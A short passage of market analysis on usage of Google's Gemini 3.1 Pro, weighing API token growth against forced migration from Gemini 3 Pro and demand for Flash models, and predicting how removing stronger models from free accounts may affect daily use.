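Token volume is the best evidence in its favour. API use rose by about 60% between the February and April announcements, the fastest growth in the table. But Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March, so some of 3.1 Pro's traffic came from customers who had to switch models. Google's cheaper Flash models were also available throughout, and in July Pichai described strong demand for them. Token volumes by model would help to settle the question, but Alphabet doesn't publish them.

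API use then grew another 40% between July and October, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro was well behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 9 October Google removed the Flash and Pro models from free accounts, leaving only the smaller Flash-Lite. If many people had been using the app for its stronger models, the results for the last quarter of 2026 should show a fall in daily use. If daily use keeps rising, distribution and convenience probably matter more to most users than having the best model.
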